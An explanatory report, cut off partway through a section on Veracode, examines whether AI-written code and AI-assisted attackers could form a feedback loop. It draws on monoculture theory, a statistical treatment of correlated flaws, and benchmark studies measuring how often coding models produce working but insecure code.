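# Feedback loops between AI-written vulnerable code and AI attackers

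## The proposed loop and the claims it depends on

AI systems write a large share of new software, and both defenders and attackers use AI to search software for security flaws. These uses could form a feedback loop. Coding assistants would repeatedly produce the same kinds of flaws, attackers using AI would be unusually good at finding them, and the insecure programs would make the next round worse, for example because AI developers train new models on them. If every step held, software would become easier to attack as AI wrote more of it. However, any step could fail, and the same AI systems also find and repair flaws, which makes software harder to attack.

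A *coding assistant* is any AI system that writes or edits code on request, from a tool that finishes a half-typed line to an agent that builds a whole program. In *vibe coding*, a person describes the software they want to a coding assistant and accepts the code with little or no review.

### A web form with a hole in it

Suppose a shop's website has a form where visitors search a database for products by name. A careless programmer builds the database command by pasting the visitor's text into it. The database receives a single string, with nothing to mark which part the visitor wrote, so a visitor who types fragments of the database's command language can change the command and might read other customers' orders. In the safe version, which is hardly any longer, the program sends the visitor's text separately as data, and the database never runs it as a command.

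The hole is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. This type is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language that most such databases use. A public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, numbers the known types of flaw. Each numbered type is a *weakness class*, or CWE for short, and SQL injection is CWE-89. A *CVE*, from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public record of one vulnerability in one product. Thousands of CVEs fall under CWE-89. But if the shop wrote the form only for its own site, the hole will probably never get a CVE, because nobody else runs that program. CVE counts therefore miss most software of that kind.

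Attackers cannot always exploit a weakness in the code. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, call a flaw a hazard, which becomes a risk only if an attacker can reliably exploit it. An attack on the shop might fail because its program removes everything except letters before the text reaches the database, or because the form is on an internal page that no outsider can open. Security researchers use *attack surface* to mean the parts of a program that outsiders can reach and try to misuse.

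Researchers look for flaws in two main ways. *Static analysis* searches source code for known insecure patterns without running it. On the shop's form, a static tool would trace the visitor's text into the database command and raise a warning. This is fast enough for millions of files, but the tool may raise the same warning for the internal page that nobody outside can open. A *dynamic security test* runs the program, sends hostile input through the form and checks what comes back. A successful attack shows that the flaw is real, at least in that setup, but a failed one is less conclusive because some other input might have worked.

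Both methods miss some faults. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a static analyzer covers only the classes of fault it was written to detect, and that a fuzzer (a dynamic tool that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs) finds crashes but misses leaks that don't cause one. Suppose the shop lets any logged-in customer open any other customer's order. Every line of that code may look correct. It is wrong only because the owner intended orders to be private, and neither kind of tool can check for that unless someone writes the rule down.

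### Why a model repeats flaws from public code

Language models learn to write code by predicting the code in huge collections of existing programs. Much of it comes from public repositories, where programmers share their projects. According to *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), the first version of one such collection, The Stack, held six terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages, and OpenAI trained its early code model Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. Public repositories mostly do not enforce secure coding, and they have no process for removing code with known vulnerabilities. They contain many forms like the shop's, some safe and some unsafe. A model trained on many examples of the unsafe pattern will tend to reproduce it where the surrounding code looks similar.

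Testing whether the code works does little to correct this. Ji and colleagues note that developers have often trained code models to do well on functionality benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that checks whether a program gives the right answers. Both versions of the shop's form would pass such a test, because both find the product when an ordinary visitor types its name.

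Training data is only part of the explanation, and Ji and colleagues present it that way. Public code also contains many safe versions, along with many explanations of how SQL injection works and how to prevent it. Imitation explains why a model can write the unsafe version, but researchers need experiments to find out how often it does.

### How much code AI writes

Nobody has measured AI's share of all new code, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out. The published figures count different things, so they cannot be combined into one estimate.

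The broadest count comes from GitHub, where programmers propose changes through *pull requests*, which a reviewer accepts, adjusts or rejects. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reported from the company's data that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an AI agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. That share amounted to 110 million pull requests. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, describes the share as a minimum. Autocomplete suggestions, for example, leave no trace in a repository. Pull requests also vary widely in size, so the share of code could be quite different.

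JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they said that agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month, and that they had written about 38% with some AI help and about 27% by hand. The percentages add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. The averages also count each developer equally, regardless of how much code they produce. If the heaviest users of agents produce more code than their colleagues, which seems likely, the agents' share of the total is higher than 47%.

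The breakdown by language matters for security. Developers who mainly use JavaScript, TypeScript or Go reported the highest agent shares, around 54% to 55%. C and C++ developers still wrote 38% by hand, the most of any group. C programs are especially prone to memory errors, while JavaScript and TypeScript are the everyday languages of websites. So the AI share is highest roughly where one would expect to find forms like the shop's.

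Some companies report much larger numbers for their own code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, so it is not vibe coding in the sense above. Anthropic reported 90% for its own code in the filing for its stock market listing, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Both companies sell AI coding tools. Fortune (2026) observed in January that insiders have reasons to talk up their own products, and that many software companies outside the leading labs reported significantly lower shares.

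These figures fit a guess that AI writes around half of professional developers' code in mid-2026 and that the share is rising fast. The loop depends on how much AI-written code runs where attackers can reach it, which none of these figures measure.

### From CSET's warning to four claims

In a 2024 report published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, Ji and colleagues gave an early statement of the training-data part of the loop. They wrote that "today's outputs are likely to become tomorrow's training data". The first code models were certainly trained mostly on human-written code, in their view, but later training data would contain more and more AI-written code, including its flaws. They called the effect on future models unknown. Their loop runs from model to repository and back to model, so it needs no AI attacker. Ghanem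 describes a different loop, in which related AI models build, defend and test the same software and may all miss the same things.

The version with attackers in it depends on four claims:

1. AI writes insecure code often enough to matter.
2. Its flaws are correlated across programs: they occur together in separate programs more often than chance would produce.
3. AI attackers find these flaws more easily than other flaws.
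4. The result feeds back, through training data, through the volume of new code or through what attackers learn.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. AI could write insecure code with correlated flaws that AI attackers find easily, but without feedback there would be no loop. The world would have a lot of similar, fragile software, which is bad, but the problem would not necessarily get worse with each round.

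**AI-written code must be insecure often enough to matter.** People wrote forms like the shop's long before AI did, so the claim depends on how AI-written code compares with human-written code. It would be doubtful if AI-written programs, after ordinary review, had no more exploitable flaws than human-written programs for the same job, although a large increase in the amount of code could still raise the total. In mid-2025 Aitel and Geer treated it as open whether AI code has more bugs, fewer bugs or new kinds of bugs. They also ask whether bugs are sparse or dense, because fixing one bug out of six is progress but fixing one out of 6,000 is irrelevant. Similarly, if existing software already has far more holes than attackers can use, a few more from AI change little.

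Laboratory experiments give the cleanest evidence on this claim because researchers can set many models the same task and test every answer. But they can mislead, because their prompts may not resemble those of a typical user. Ji and colleagues, for example, took theirs from a set designed to draw out particular weaknesses. Scans of public code come closer to real use, but researchers first have to work out which code AI wrote.

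**Correlated across programs.** The claim is that AI-written programs resemble one another in their flaws more than the work of separate human programmers does. Finding SQL injection in many AI-written programs is not enough to establish this, because it turns up in many human-written ones too. People learn from the same textbooks and copy the same idioms, as Ghanem concedes. Researchers can test the claim by giving one task to the same model many times, or to models from several developers, and comparing where the answers go wrong. They need public code to test whether the pattern survives in deployed software, after people have edited the code. The claim matters because of the worry about *software monoculture*, a population of programs so alike that one flaw affects many of them.

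**Easier for AI attackers.** If AI attackers simply get better at finding every kind of flaw, that is a serious problem, but it does not support this claim, which needs a difference between AI-written code and the rest. There is even an argument for the opposite. On Ghanem's account, models with similar training share blind spots, so a flaw that one model tends to write is a flaw that a related model tends to miss. Ghanem is explicit that this remains a hypothesis across all three roles of building, defending and testing. He also proposes a way to measure it for any pair of builder and checker:

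$$\rho = \frac{\text{checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws}}{\text{checker's miss rate on flaws from elsewhere}}$$

A value of 1 means that the builder and the checker fail independently, and a value above 1 means that the checker is especially likely to miss that builder's mistakes. If an attacker takes the checker's place, the loop depends on a value below 1, whereas shared blind spots would push the value above 1. The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which the same AI attacker works on matched programs, some written by AI and some by people. Records of real attacks can confirm that attackers used AI or hit AI-written software, but without a comparison group they cannot show that AI authorship made the difference.

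**Feeding back.** The three routes need different evidence, and one can fail without the others failing. Researchers can test the training-data route by training models on AI-written code and measuring whether their output becomes less secure. This route would be less plausible if new models kept writing more secure code while public repositories filled with AI-written code, perhaps because developers filter their data or reward secure answers during training.

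In the volume route, flaws increase because there is more code, even if the rate of flaws per program stays constant. GitHub merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September 2026, up from 402 million two years earlier. Rojas reports that pull requests from agents touch several files more often than others do (87% against 79%), which can leave a reviewer with more to check. Flaws would not accumulate this way if AI reviewers caught and fixed them as fast as AI authors added them. Testing this requires tracking public code and vulnerability records over time.

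Attackers' learning is the hardest route to observe, because attackers do not publish what they know. Aitel and Geer describe one way attackers could learn. AI tools can read a security patch and work out which flaw it fixed, so attackers can learn about flaws from the fixes. If many programs share a flaw, attackers can use what they learn from one patch against the others. But defenders can read the same patches, and this route weakens wherever they find and fix the similar programs first.

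## Why shared flaws could matter more than scattered ones

Whether AI-written programs share their flaws matters only if shared flaws do more harm than the same number of scattered ones. Security researchers argued about this long before AI wrote code, and their main example was Microsoft Windows.

### The argument over Windows

Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, according to the research firm IDC. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that this dominance was itself a danger. They worried about *cascade failure*, in which an attack spreads uncontrollably from machine to machine. The Nimda and Slammer worms had spread through Windows machines this way. Geer and colleagues wrote that the worms spread so fast because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

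Spare machines don't protect against a shared flaw. A backup generator protects a hospital because the two power supplies are unlikely to fail at once, but a second computer with the same vulnerability can be compromised by the same attack. So Geer and colleagues recommended using more than one kind of operating system. The trade group that published their report had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance during antitrust proceedings. That is a reason to read the report's policy advice with care, though the point about spare machines doesn't depend on who published it.

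Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later found three weaknesses in the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) pointed out that the Storm worm reached at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. Diversity is also expensive, and experts running one system may secure it better than less expert staff could secure two. Finally, Schneier argued that "two is little better than one", since a choice between two systems offers far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties in South America.

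The US Air Force faced the question in practice when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell (Schneider is not Schneier), brought together 18 speakers in October 2007 to discuss the plan. In the resulting report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separated three kinds of attack:

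| Attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of identical systems | Effect of diverse systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | Mistakes in setting up a system | Safer, because experts can get one setup right | Riskier, because every setup is a new chance for a mistake |
| Technology | Programming or design errors | Riskier, because one attack works everywhere | Safer, because an attack that works on one may fail on the next |
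| Trust | Machines that trust others in their network | Fewer different ways in | Riskier, because one weak machine opens the way to the rest |

The workshop participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common, although nobody gave them data on this. Schneider therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead and prepare for attackers to switch to technology attacks afterwards.

The hole in the shop's search form is a programming error, so attacks on it are technology attacks, which sameness makes worse. AI-written programs differ from the Air Force's monoculture, though, because each may run on its own server, set up by whoever asked for it. If these programs do share programming errors, they could combine the main drawback of a monoculture, that one attack works on many systems, with the main drawback of diversity, that each system has to be configured securely on its own.

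Schneider's remedy for technology attacks would not help the shop either. In this remedy, called *artificial diversity*, a tool randomly changes details of each copy of a program, such as where it keeps things in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack that relies on an exact memory location then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. But SQL injection works through what the program does, which is the same in every copy. Schneider also noted that these tools did not handle interpreted languages, which include JavaScript.

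### The same average with a fatter tail

Suppose developers build $N = 1{,}000$ programs, each with a $p = 10\%$ chance of containing a particular flaw. The correlation between any two programs in whether they have the flaw is $r$. When $r=0$, knowing that one program has the flaw doesn't change the odds that another does, and when $r=1$, either all of them have it or none do.

The expected number of flawed programs is $Np = 100$, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from 100, does depend on it. Each program contributes $p(1-p)$, and each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of programs contributes $r\,p(1-p)$. Adding these up gives

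$$\text{variance} = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r]$$

The standard deviation is the square root of that:

| Correlation $r$ | Expected number flawed | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 |

There are 999,000 ordered pairs, so even a correlation of 0.01, which a small study would probably miss, more than triples the spread.

If 20 kinds of flaw each have a 10% chance of appearing in a program, and there is no correlation, every kind turns up in roughly 100 programs, and the most common in perhaps 118. For $r=0.1$, the spread also depends on the shape of the distribution. A common choice is the beta-binomial, which *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) used to estimate correlation in network attacks. Under that assumption, about one kind in 20 would turn up in 300 programs or more,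 and about one in nine would turn up in ten or fewer. The average number of flaws is the same with or without correlation. However, attackers can choose which flaw to go after, and with correlation there is probably one common enough to be worth targeting.

Attackers would choose a shared flaw because they can reuse the discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that finding a flaw takes 100 hours and using a known flaw against one program takes one hour. Attacking a hundred programs would then take 10,100 hours if their flaws are unrelated, but 200 if they all share one. The actual saving depends on how alike the flaws are. Unlike two copies of Windows, which are identical, two AI-written search forms might both allow SQL injection but have little else in common, so an attacker would have to redo some of the work for each.

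Correlation raises the expected loss only if damage grows faster than the number of flawed programs, for instance because attackers bother only with common flaws or because too few people can do emergency repairs. If each flawed program costs its owner $1,000 and does no further damage, the expected loss is $100,000 at any value of $r$. Even then, correlation makes very large losses more likely, which is a problem for anyone who has to survive the worst year, such as an insurer. In the early 2000s, fear of a "cyber hurricane" that would hit many customers at once led reinsurers to stop covering cyber risk, according to *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019).

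### When each user gains and the group loses

A result about hiring suggests that shared flaws might matter even if AI made each program a little safer. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a group can do worse by sharing an algorithm even though every member does better by adopting it.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in a random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The algorithm is more accurate than a human, but it gives both firms the same ranking. If both use it, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the list. Its own evaluator would have ranked the candidates independently, and might have spotted a good one whom the algorithm ranked too low.

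The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on each list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if both kept their human evaluators, and this harm can arise without any unusual event.

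The effect can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples with three candidates, the firms lose about 4% of the total value of their hires. In another with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of the 0.552 it could have had. The effect disappears under one standard model of ranking errors, and if the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it is better for everyone.

Little of this carries over directly to code. The harm in the hiring model comes from scarcity, because two firms cannot hire the same person, whereas any number of shops can use the safe database command. Suppose a coding assistant cuts the chance of a flaw from 12% to 10% and raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1. Among 1,000 programs, the expected number with flaws falls from 120 to 100, which is an improvement if there are no attackers. So the version for code holds only if an attacker reuses discoveries, although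 the hiring result holds without any shock.

The incentive does carry over. A developer choosing an assistant compares 12% with 10% and picks the assistant. The developer has no reason to consider that this choice slightly increases the reward for anyone who learns which flaws the assistant tends to produce, since most of the harm falls on other people. Developers could all choose sensibly and still produce programs that are, as a group, more attractive to attack.

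Developers might try to get diversity back by running the assistant again or by using several. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied a simpler case. They asked how often programs that learn to give yes-or-no answers from examples make the same mistake when all are trained on one dataset. If the mistake comes from random choices during training, retraining on the same data with new random choices helps. If it comes from the data, retraining does little, and only more data will help. For example, if the data contain no members of a small group of qualified applicants, every program trained on them may reject those applicants.

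Similarly, rerunning a model might help if it writes the unsafe form only occasionally, by chance, but not if it learned that form as the normal way to search a database. Switching to another company's assistant might not help much either if both companies trained their assistants on the same public repositories. This is only an analogy, since Cohen and colleagues did not study code.

### One repair for many programs

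Sameness also helps defenders. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), Geer saw only two options: embrace monoculture to manage risk consistently, or avoid it to survive. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis took the first option further in *Application Communities*, proposing that separate copies of the same program watch for flaws and attacks together, so that a copy that detects one can warn the others.

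Shared flaws can save defenders work for the same reason they save attackers work. If 300 programs contain the same flaw, one new rule in a static analysis tool might find it in all of them, while 300 unrelated flaws could need many rules. If the flaw comes from a shared library, the library's maintainers can correct it once. If it comes from a model's tendency to write code a certain way, the model's developer can train that tendency away, which no one can do for millions of human programmers.

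These repairs reach different programs. A scanner rule helps only where somebody runs the scanner and acts on the warning. A library change helps the programs that install the new version. A model update changes the code the model writes from then on, but the shop's form stays the same unless someone asks the new model to look at it. Windows had one vendor that could send the same repair to a large share of its users, whereas a thousand vibe-coded shops have a thousand owners, many of whom may not know that there is anything to repair.

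For this reason, the defenders' advantage looks stronger for future code than for code already in use. If model developers fix shared habits quickly, a high correlation between flaws could help defenders, because one correction would prevent a large share of new flaws. The worst case is a habit that persists through several years of models while unmaintained programs accumulate. Secure defaults in libraries could help even before anyone finds a particular flaw.

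### Deciding what counts as too alike

These arguments depend heavily on the value of $r$, which in turn depends on what one expects independent programs to look like. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) showed how much this expectation matters in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using models that answer multiple-choice questions.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 questions, and of 451 mostly open-weight models to 11,994 harder ones. Earlier researchers had found that such models agree more than their accuracy would predict. For example, two independent models that each get 80% of questions right should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them. The reanalysis changed only the assumption that all questions are equally hard. Much of the correlation between models then disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

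The opposite error, missing a correlation that exists, is also possible. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, which are likely to resemble one another, they found almost no correlation. It appeared as they added models from other developers. If similar models all get a question wrong, the question looks hard, and only a comparison with different models can show that it is hard just for that group. For the 72 models, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether monoculture was absent or hidden. The larger set gave a clearer answer, because its models clustered by developer rather than by the topics they were good at.

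They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation. In the example of the 20 kinds of flaw, the beta-binomial numbers would be exactly the same if each kind had its own rate, high for some and low for others, and the programs were independent. An analyst who treats those rates as facts about the flaws will report no correlation, while one who expects every flaw to have the same rate will report a correlation of 0.1.

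The same thing happens with coding tasks. Suppose two unrelated assistants each leave the SQL hole in 10% of their programs. If their mistakes were independent across all tasks, both would leave it on 1% of tasks. But if only half the tasks involve a database, and each assistant independently leaves the hole in 20% of those, both leave it on 2% of all tasks. That is a correlation of 0.11, even though neither assistant influenced the other or learned from the same data. It is slightly higher than the correlation that raised the standard deviation from 9.5 to 95.

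Human programmers would produce shared flaws too. According to Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, mathematical models of software built by separate teams predict that any remaining common influence, even receiving the same inputs, will make the programs' failures positively correlated. Experiments with such teams have found strong correlations, so the correlation in AI-written code should be compared with that in human-written code rather than with zero.

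Jo and colleagues leave open what baseline would suit free-form output such as code. The claim about AI-written code compares AI with people, so human-written code could be the baseline. Researchers could give the same tasks to AI and to many separate programmers, then compare the correlation $r$ for pairs of AI programs with that for pairs of human programs. Suppose half the tasks use a database, and only those tasks can produce the hole. People leave it in 20% of their programs on every database task, while the AI leaves it in 40% of its programs on half the database tasks and never on the others. Both have an overall rate of 10%, but the correlation is 0.11 for people and 0.33 for the AI, and the difference is the excess that the claim is about. Researchers should not estimate task difficulty from AI programs alone, because a task would then look hard whenever every model wrote the same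 flaw.

The choice of population matters as much. Students may make different mistakes from professionals, and tasks that researchers picked to draw out one weakness class will exaggerate how often programs share it. An average over all pairs of models would not describe deployed software, because it ignores how much each assistant is used. If three assistants write 50%, 30% and 20% of the programs, two programs picked at random come from the same assistant 38% of the time. Researchers also have to decide whether two programs share a flaw when both fall under CWE-89 or only when nearly the same attack works on both. The stricter definition fits the theory better, because attackers benefit from shared flaws by reusing attacks.

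Human-written programs for the comparison are also becoming harder to find. There is plenty of older public code, but it uses older libraries, so its flaws would differ from those in AI-written code partly because of its age.

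## Experiments on how often AI writes insecure code

Shared flaws do little harm if AI rarely writes flawed code. Researchers have been measuring how often it does since the first coding assistants appeared. Pearce and colleagues gave one of them, GitHub Copilot, programming tasks built around high-risk weakness classes. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, as Kadam (2026) recounts in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies. Tihanyi and colleagues later examined 331,000 C programs from nine models with formal verification, which checks a program mathematically instead of trying out inputs. At least 62% were vulnerable, with only minor differences between models, as Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) note in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*

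Both percentages depend heavily on the tasks. Pearce and colleagues chose tasks where an assistant might make mistakes, and Tihanyi and colleagues tested only C, a language in which memory errors are common. Neither figure estimates how often an assistant's everyday code is flawed.

### Testing function and security together

If a test measures only security, a model could get a perfect score by writing code that does nothing. The shop's search form, for example, can't be vulnerable to SQL injection if it never contacts the database. Even so, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) found that most evaluations of methods for generating secure code tested security and function separately, on different datasets.

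Testing whether code is both working and secure can change the verdict on a method. Santos de Moura and colleagues, for example, describe SafeCoder, a way of training models to write safer code, as improving security while preserving functionality. But *CWEval* (2025), a benchmark that tests each program for both, found that the SafeCoder version of a model wrote much less code that was both working and secure than the original model did. Kadam similarly found, when re-running published methods, that security methods reduced the number of warnings from detection tools far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure.

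In BaxBench, another benchmark of this kind, a model writes a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers requests from strangers. The researchers attacked the backends that passed functional tests and succeeded against around half of them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents in a way that was closer to how people use them. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from real Python projects. For each task, they took the version of a project from just before a vulnerability was repaired. One AI agent deleted the flawed feature, and another wrote a request for it without mentioning security. The agent under test then had to write the feature again inside the project. The projects average 236,000 lines of code. The researchers scored the result with the project developers' own tests, including those added with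 the repair. They checked the security tests by hand and revised any that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution.

The agent that most often wrote working code combined the model Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model read files, run commands and revise its work. It produced a working feature on 57% of the tasks, but the feature was also secure on only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79% of its working features were insecure. In one case it wrote a password check that responded measurably faster for some accounts than for others. An attacker can use that difference to learn which usernames exist, and an ordinary functional test would not catch it.

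Warnings helped only slightly, making some features secure but breaking others. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which class of weakness to avoid, the share of features that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked fell from 57% to 55.4%. When the agent had to pick the likely weaknesses itself, 14.5% of features both worked and were secure, but only 50% worked at all.

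Newer agents do better. In April 2026 the security company Endor Labs tested the coding tool Cursor with the model GPT-5.5 for its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which is based on SusVibes. The agent scored 84.9% for function and 24% for security, the highest security score of any agent listed. Kadam also found that security rises with general capability across thirteen current models. But the leading agents still wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

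### Thirty-two models on the same tasks

SusVibes measures a whole agent, so a poor result could come from the model or from the software around it. To isolate the model and see how it changed between versions, Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 32 models from seven developers. Google and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, while Alibaba (which makes Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax publish theirs. From each developer, they took three successive versions of the flagship model, and smaller, cheaper versions where these existed. The newest model dates from August 2026.

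Every model got the 119 CWEval tasks, which cover 31 weakness classes in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. In each task, the model completes a function in an unfinished source file that gives the function's name, a comment describing what it should do and the libraries it may use. The prompt doesn't mention security. One set of tests then checks whether the function does its job, and a dynamic security test runs it on an input designed to trigger one particular weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues collected 100 answers per task from each model, or 380,800 programs in total. For four of the oldest models, they reused answers that CWEval's creators had collected.

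Suppose that on one task, $p$ of the $n=100$ answers work and $b$ of them both work and pass the security test. If someone draws $k$ of the answers at random, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-\binom{n-p}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The average of this over all tasks is called func@$k$. Putting $b$ in place of $p$ gives func-sec@$k$, the chance of at least one answer that is both working and secure. The *functionality-security gap* is the difference:

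$$\Delta(k)=\text{func@}k-\text{func-sec@}k$$

With $k=1$, the gap is the share of all answers that work but are insecure. This is probably closest to vibe coding, where the user accepts the first thing that works. With $k=50$, the gap is how often a model produces a working solution but no secure one in fifty attempts.

Among the newest flagships, the gap at $k=1$ ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of every 100 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 66 were working and secure, 28 were working but insecure, and 6 didn't work. The table below shows how many percentage points each family's gap has changed since the family's first version in the study. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

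| Family | Newest flagship | Change by second version | Change by newest version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −1.1 (n.s.) | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M3 | +1.0 (n.s.) | −5.6 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3.5 | +0.5 (n.s.) | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 | −1.4 (n.s.) | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.7 Code | +0.5 (n.s.) | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7 (n.s.) |

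OpenAI's three flagships span more than two years, while MiniMax's span less than six months, so the table does not rank developers by how fast they improve. OpenAI's models improved between GPT-4o and GPT-5 but have not improved since.

The gap in Google's row also understates how much its models improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working code 69% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94% of the time. The share of answers that were both working and secure rose by about as much, so the gap between the two rates barely changed. But the share of working code that was insecure fell from about 45% to about 30%. The gap shows how much insecure code a model gives its users, while the share of working code that is insecure is a better guide to how far to trust a program that already works.

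By that reading, newer models are safer. In all seven families, the newest flagship wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the family's first flagship. Each family significantly narrowed its gap for at least one value of $k$, but none closed it. Publishing the weights made no consistent difference. Smaller models usually did not differ significantly from their flagships, but eight of the nine significant differences favored the flagship.

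CWEval is older than most of the models tested, so its tasks may be in their training data, which could exaggerate the improvement. But Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that this can't explain the weaknesses that persisted. If the models had memorized the secure answers, they should have improved on those weaknesses too.

### Persistent weaknesses, regressions and library defaults

Nearly every model failed to avoid two classes of weakness. In *log injection*, a program copies a visitor's text into its log without removing line breaks. If an online shop logs each search on its own line, a visitor could include a line break in a search and add a line that looks like a real record. *HTTP response splitting* results from the same omission in the headers, the lines of instructions that a server sends before a web page. One extra step, removing the line breaks, prevents both.

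The models are evidently capable of that step. GPT-5 took it in more than half of its working answers on response splitting, though OpenAI's next flagship lost part of this gain. In every model family, nearly all working answers on log injection were insecure. *Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale, Recupito et al.) also used CWEval and found the same two weaknesses in twelve GPT, Claude and Llama models. Since these developers train their models separately, the cause is probably something they share, such as public code that rarely takes the extra step. Testing whether the same flaws recur across whole programs requires separate experiments.

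Log injection is a modest hazard in many programs, because a forged line matters only if somebody relies on the log. Some weakness classes are also tested by only one or two tasks, so Santos de Moura and colleagues treat results for a single class as observations about those tasks, not as general facts about the class.

Some newer models also did worse than older ones on particular weaknesses. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than earlier versions on uncontrolled resource consumption, where an outsider can make a program use up its computing time. Earlier models had solved the task with a plain text search, while the newer ones used a more powerful kind of pattern matching than the task needs, which is easier to abuse. GPT-4o's working answers never contained an out-of-bounds read (a memory error in which a program reads past the end of its data), but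 those of OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. Gemini 3.1 Pro brought back two weaknesses that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated.

Cannavale and colleagues saw an even sharper change on out-of-bounds reads. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo made this error in less than 10% of their working answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 made it in all of them. Cannavale and colleagues attribute this to newer models attempting more elaborate code. A newer model can be safer on average but less safe for a particular program, so developers have to test again each time they switch.

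The programming language also mattered, most clearly for digital signatures. A website can give a logged-in user a signed token and must later check the signature to make sure nobody has forged or altered the token. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working answers in Go and 71% of those in C checked signatures improperly, compared with 4% in Python. In the answers that Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected, the insecure programs checked the signature but didn't require one particular signing method. The Python library only reads a token if the programmer names the method, so almost every Python answer named it.

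Python did worse than JavaScript on a different weakness, the unsafe loading of structured data from an untrusted source. Among working answers, 80% of those in Python were insecure, compared with none in JavaScript. JavaScript's library is safe by default. The Python prompt imported an unsafe loader along with the library, and most answers used it even though a safe one was available.

These results suggest that a secure default in a library can prevent a flaw in nearly every program that uses it, whichever model wrote the program. They also suggest that benchmark scores depend partly on the prompt. If the Python file had imported the safe loader instead, the same models would probably have scored far better. In a real project, the surrounding code can likewise make a model's output more or less secure.

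### Why Veracode's pass rate stays near 56%

The security company Veracode reports much less progress. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56%, against 55% in its first report a year earlier. Veracode asks each model to complete 80 unfinished functions in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, then checks the answers with its own static analysis tool. In each function, the model could introduce one of four flaws: SQL injection, log injection, cross-site scripting (letting a visitor's text run as code in another visitor's browser) or weak cryptography.

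Veracode sells code scanning, and its announcement, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), recommends several of its products as remedies. Because the company benefits from a headline about stalled security, there is reason to check how it arrived at the number, and the report gives enough detail to do so.

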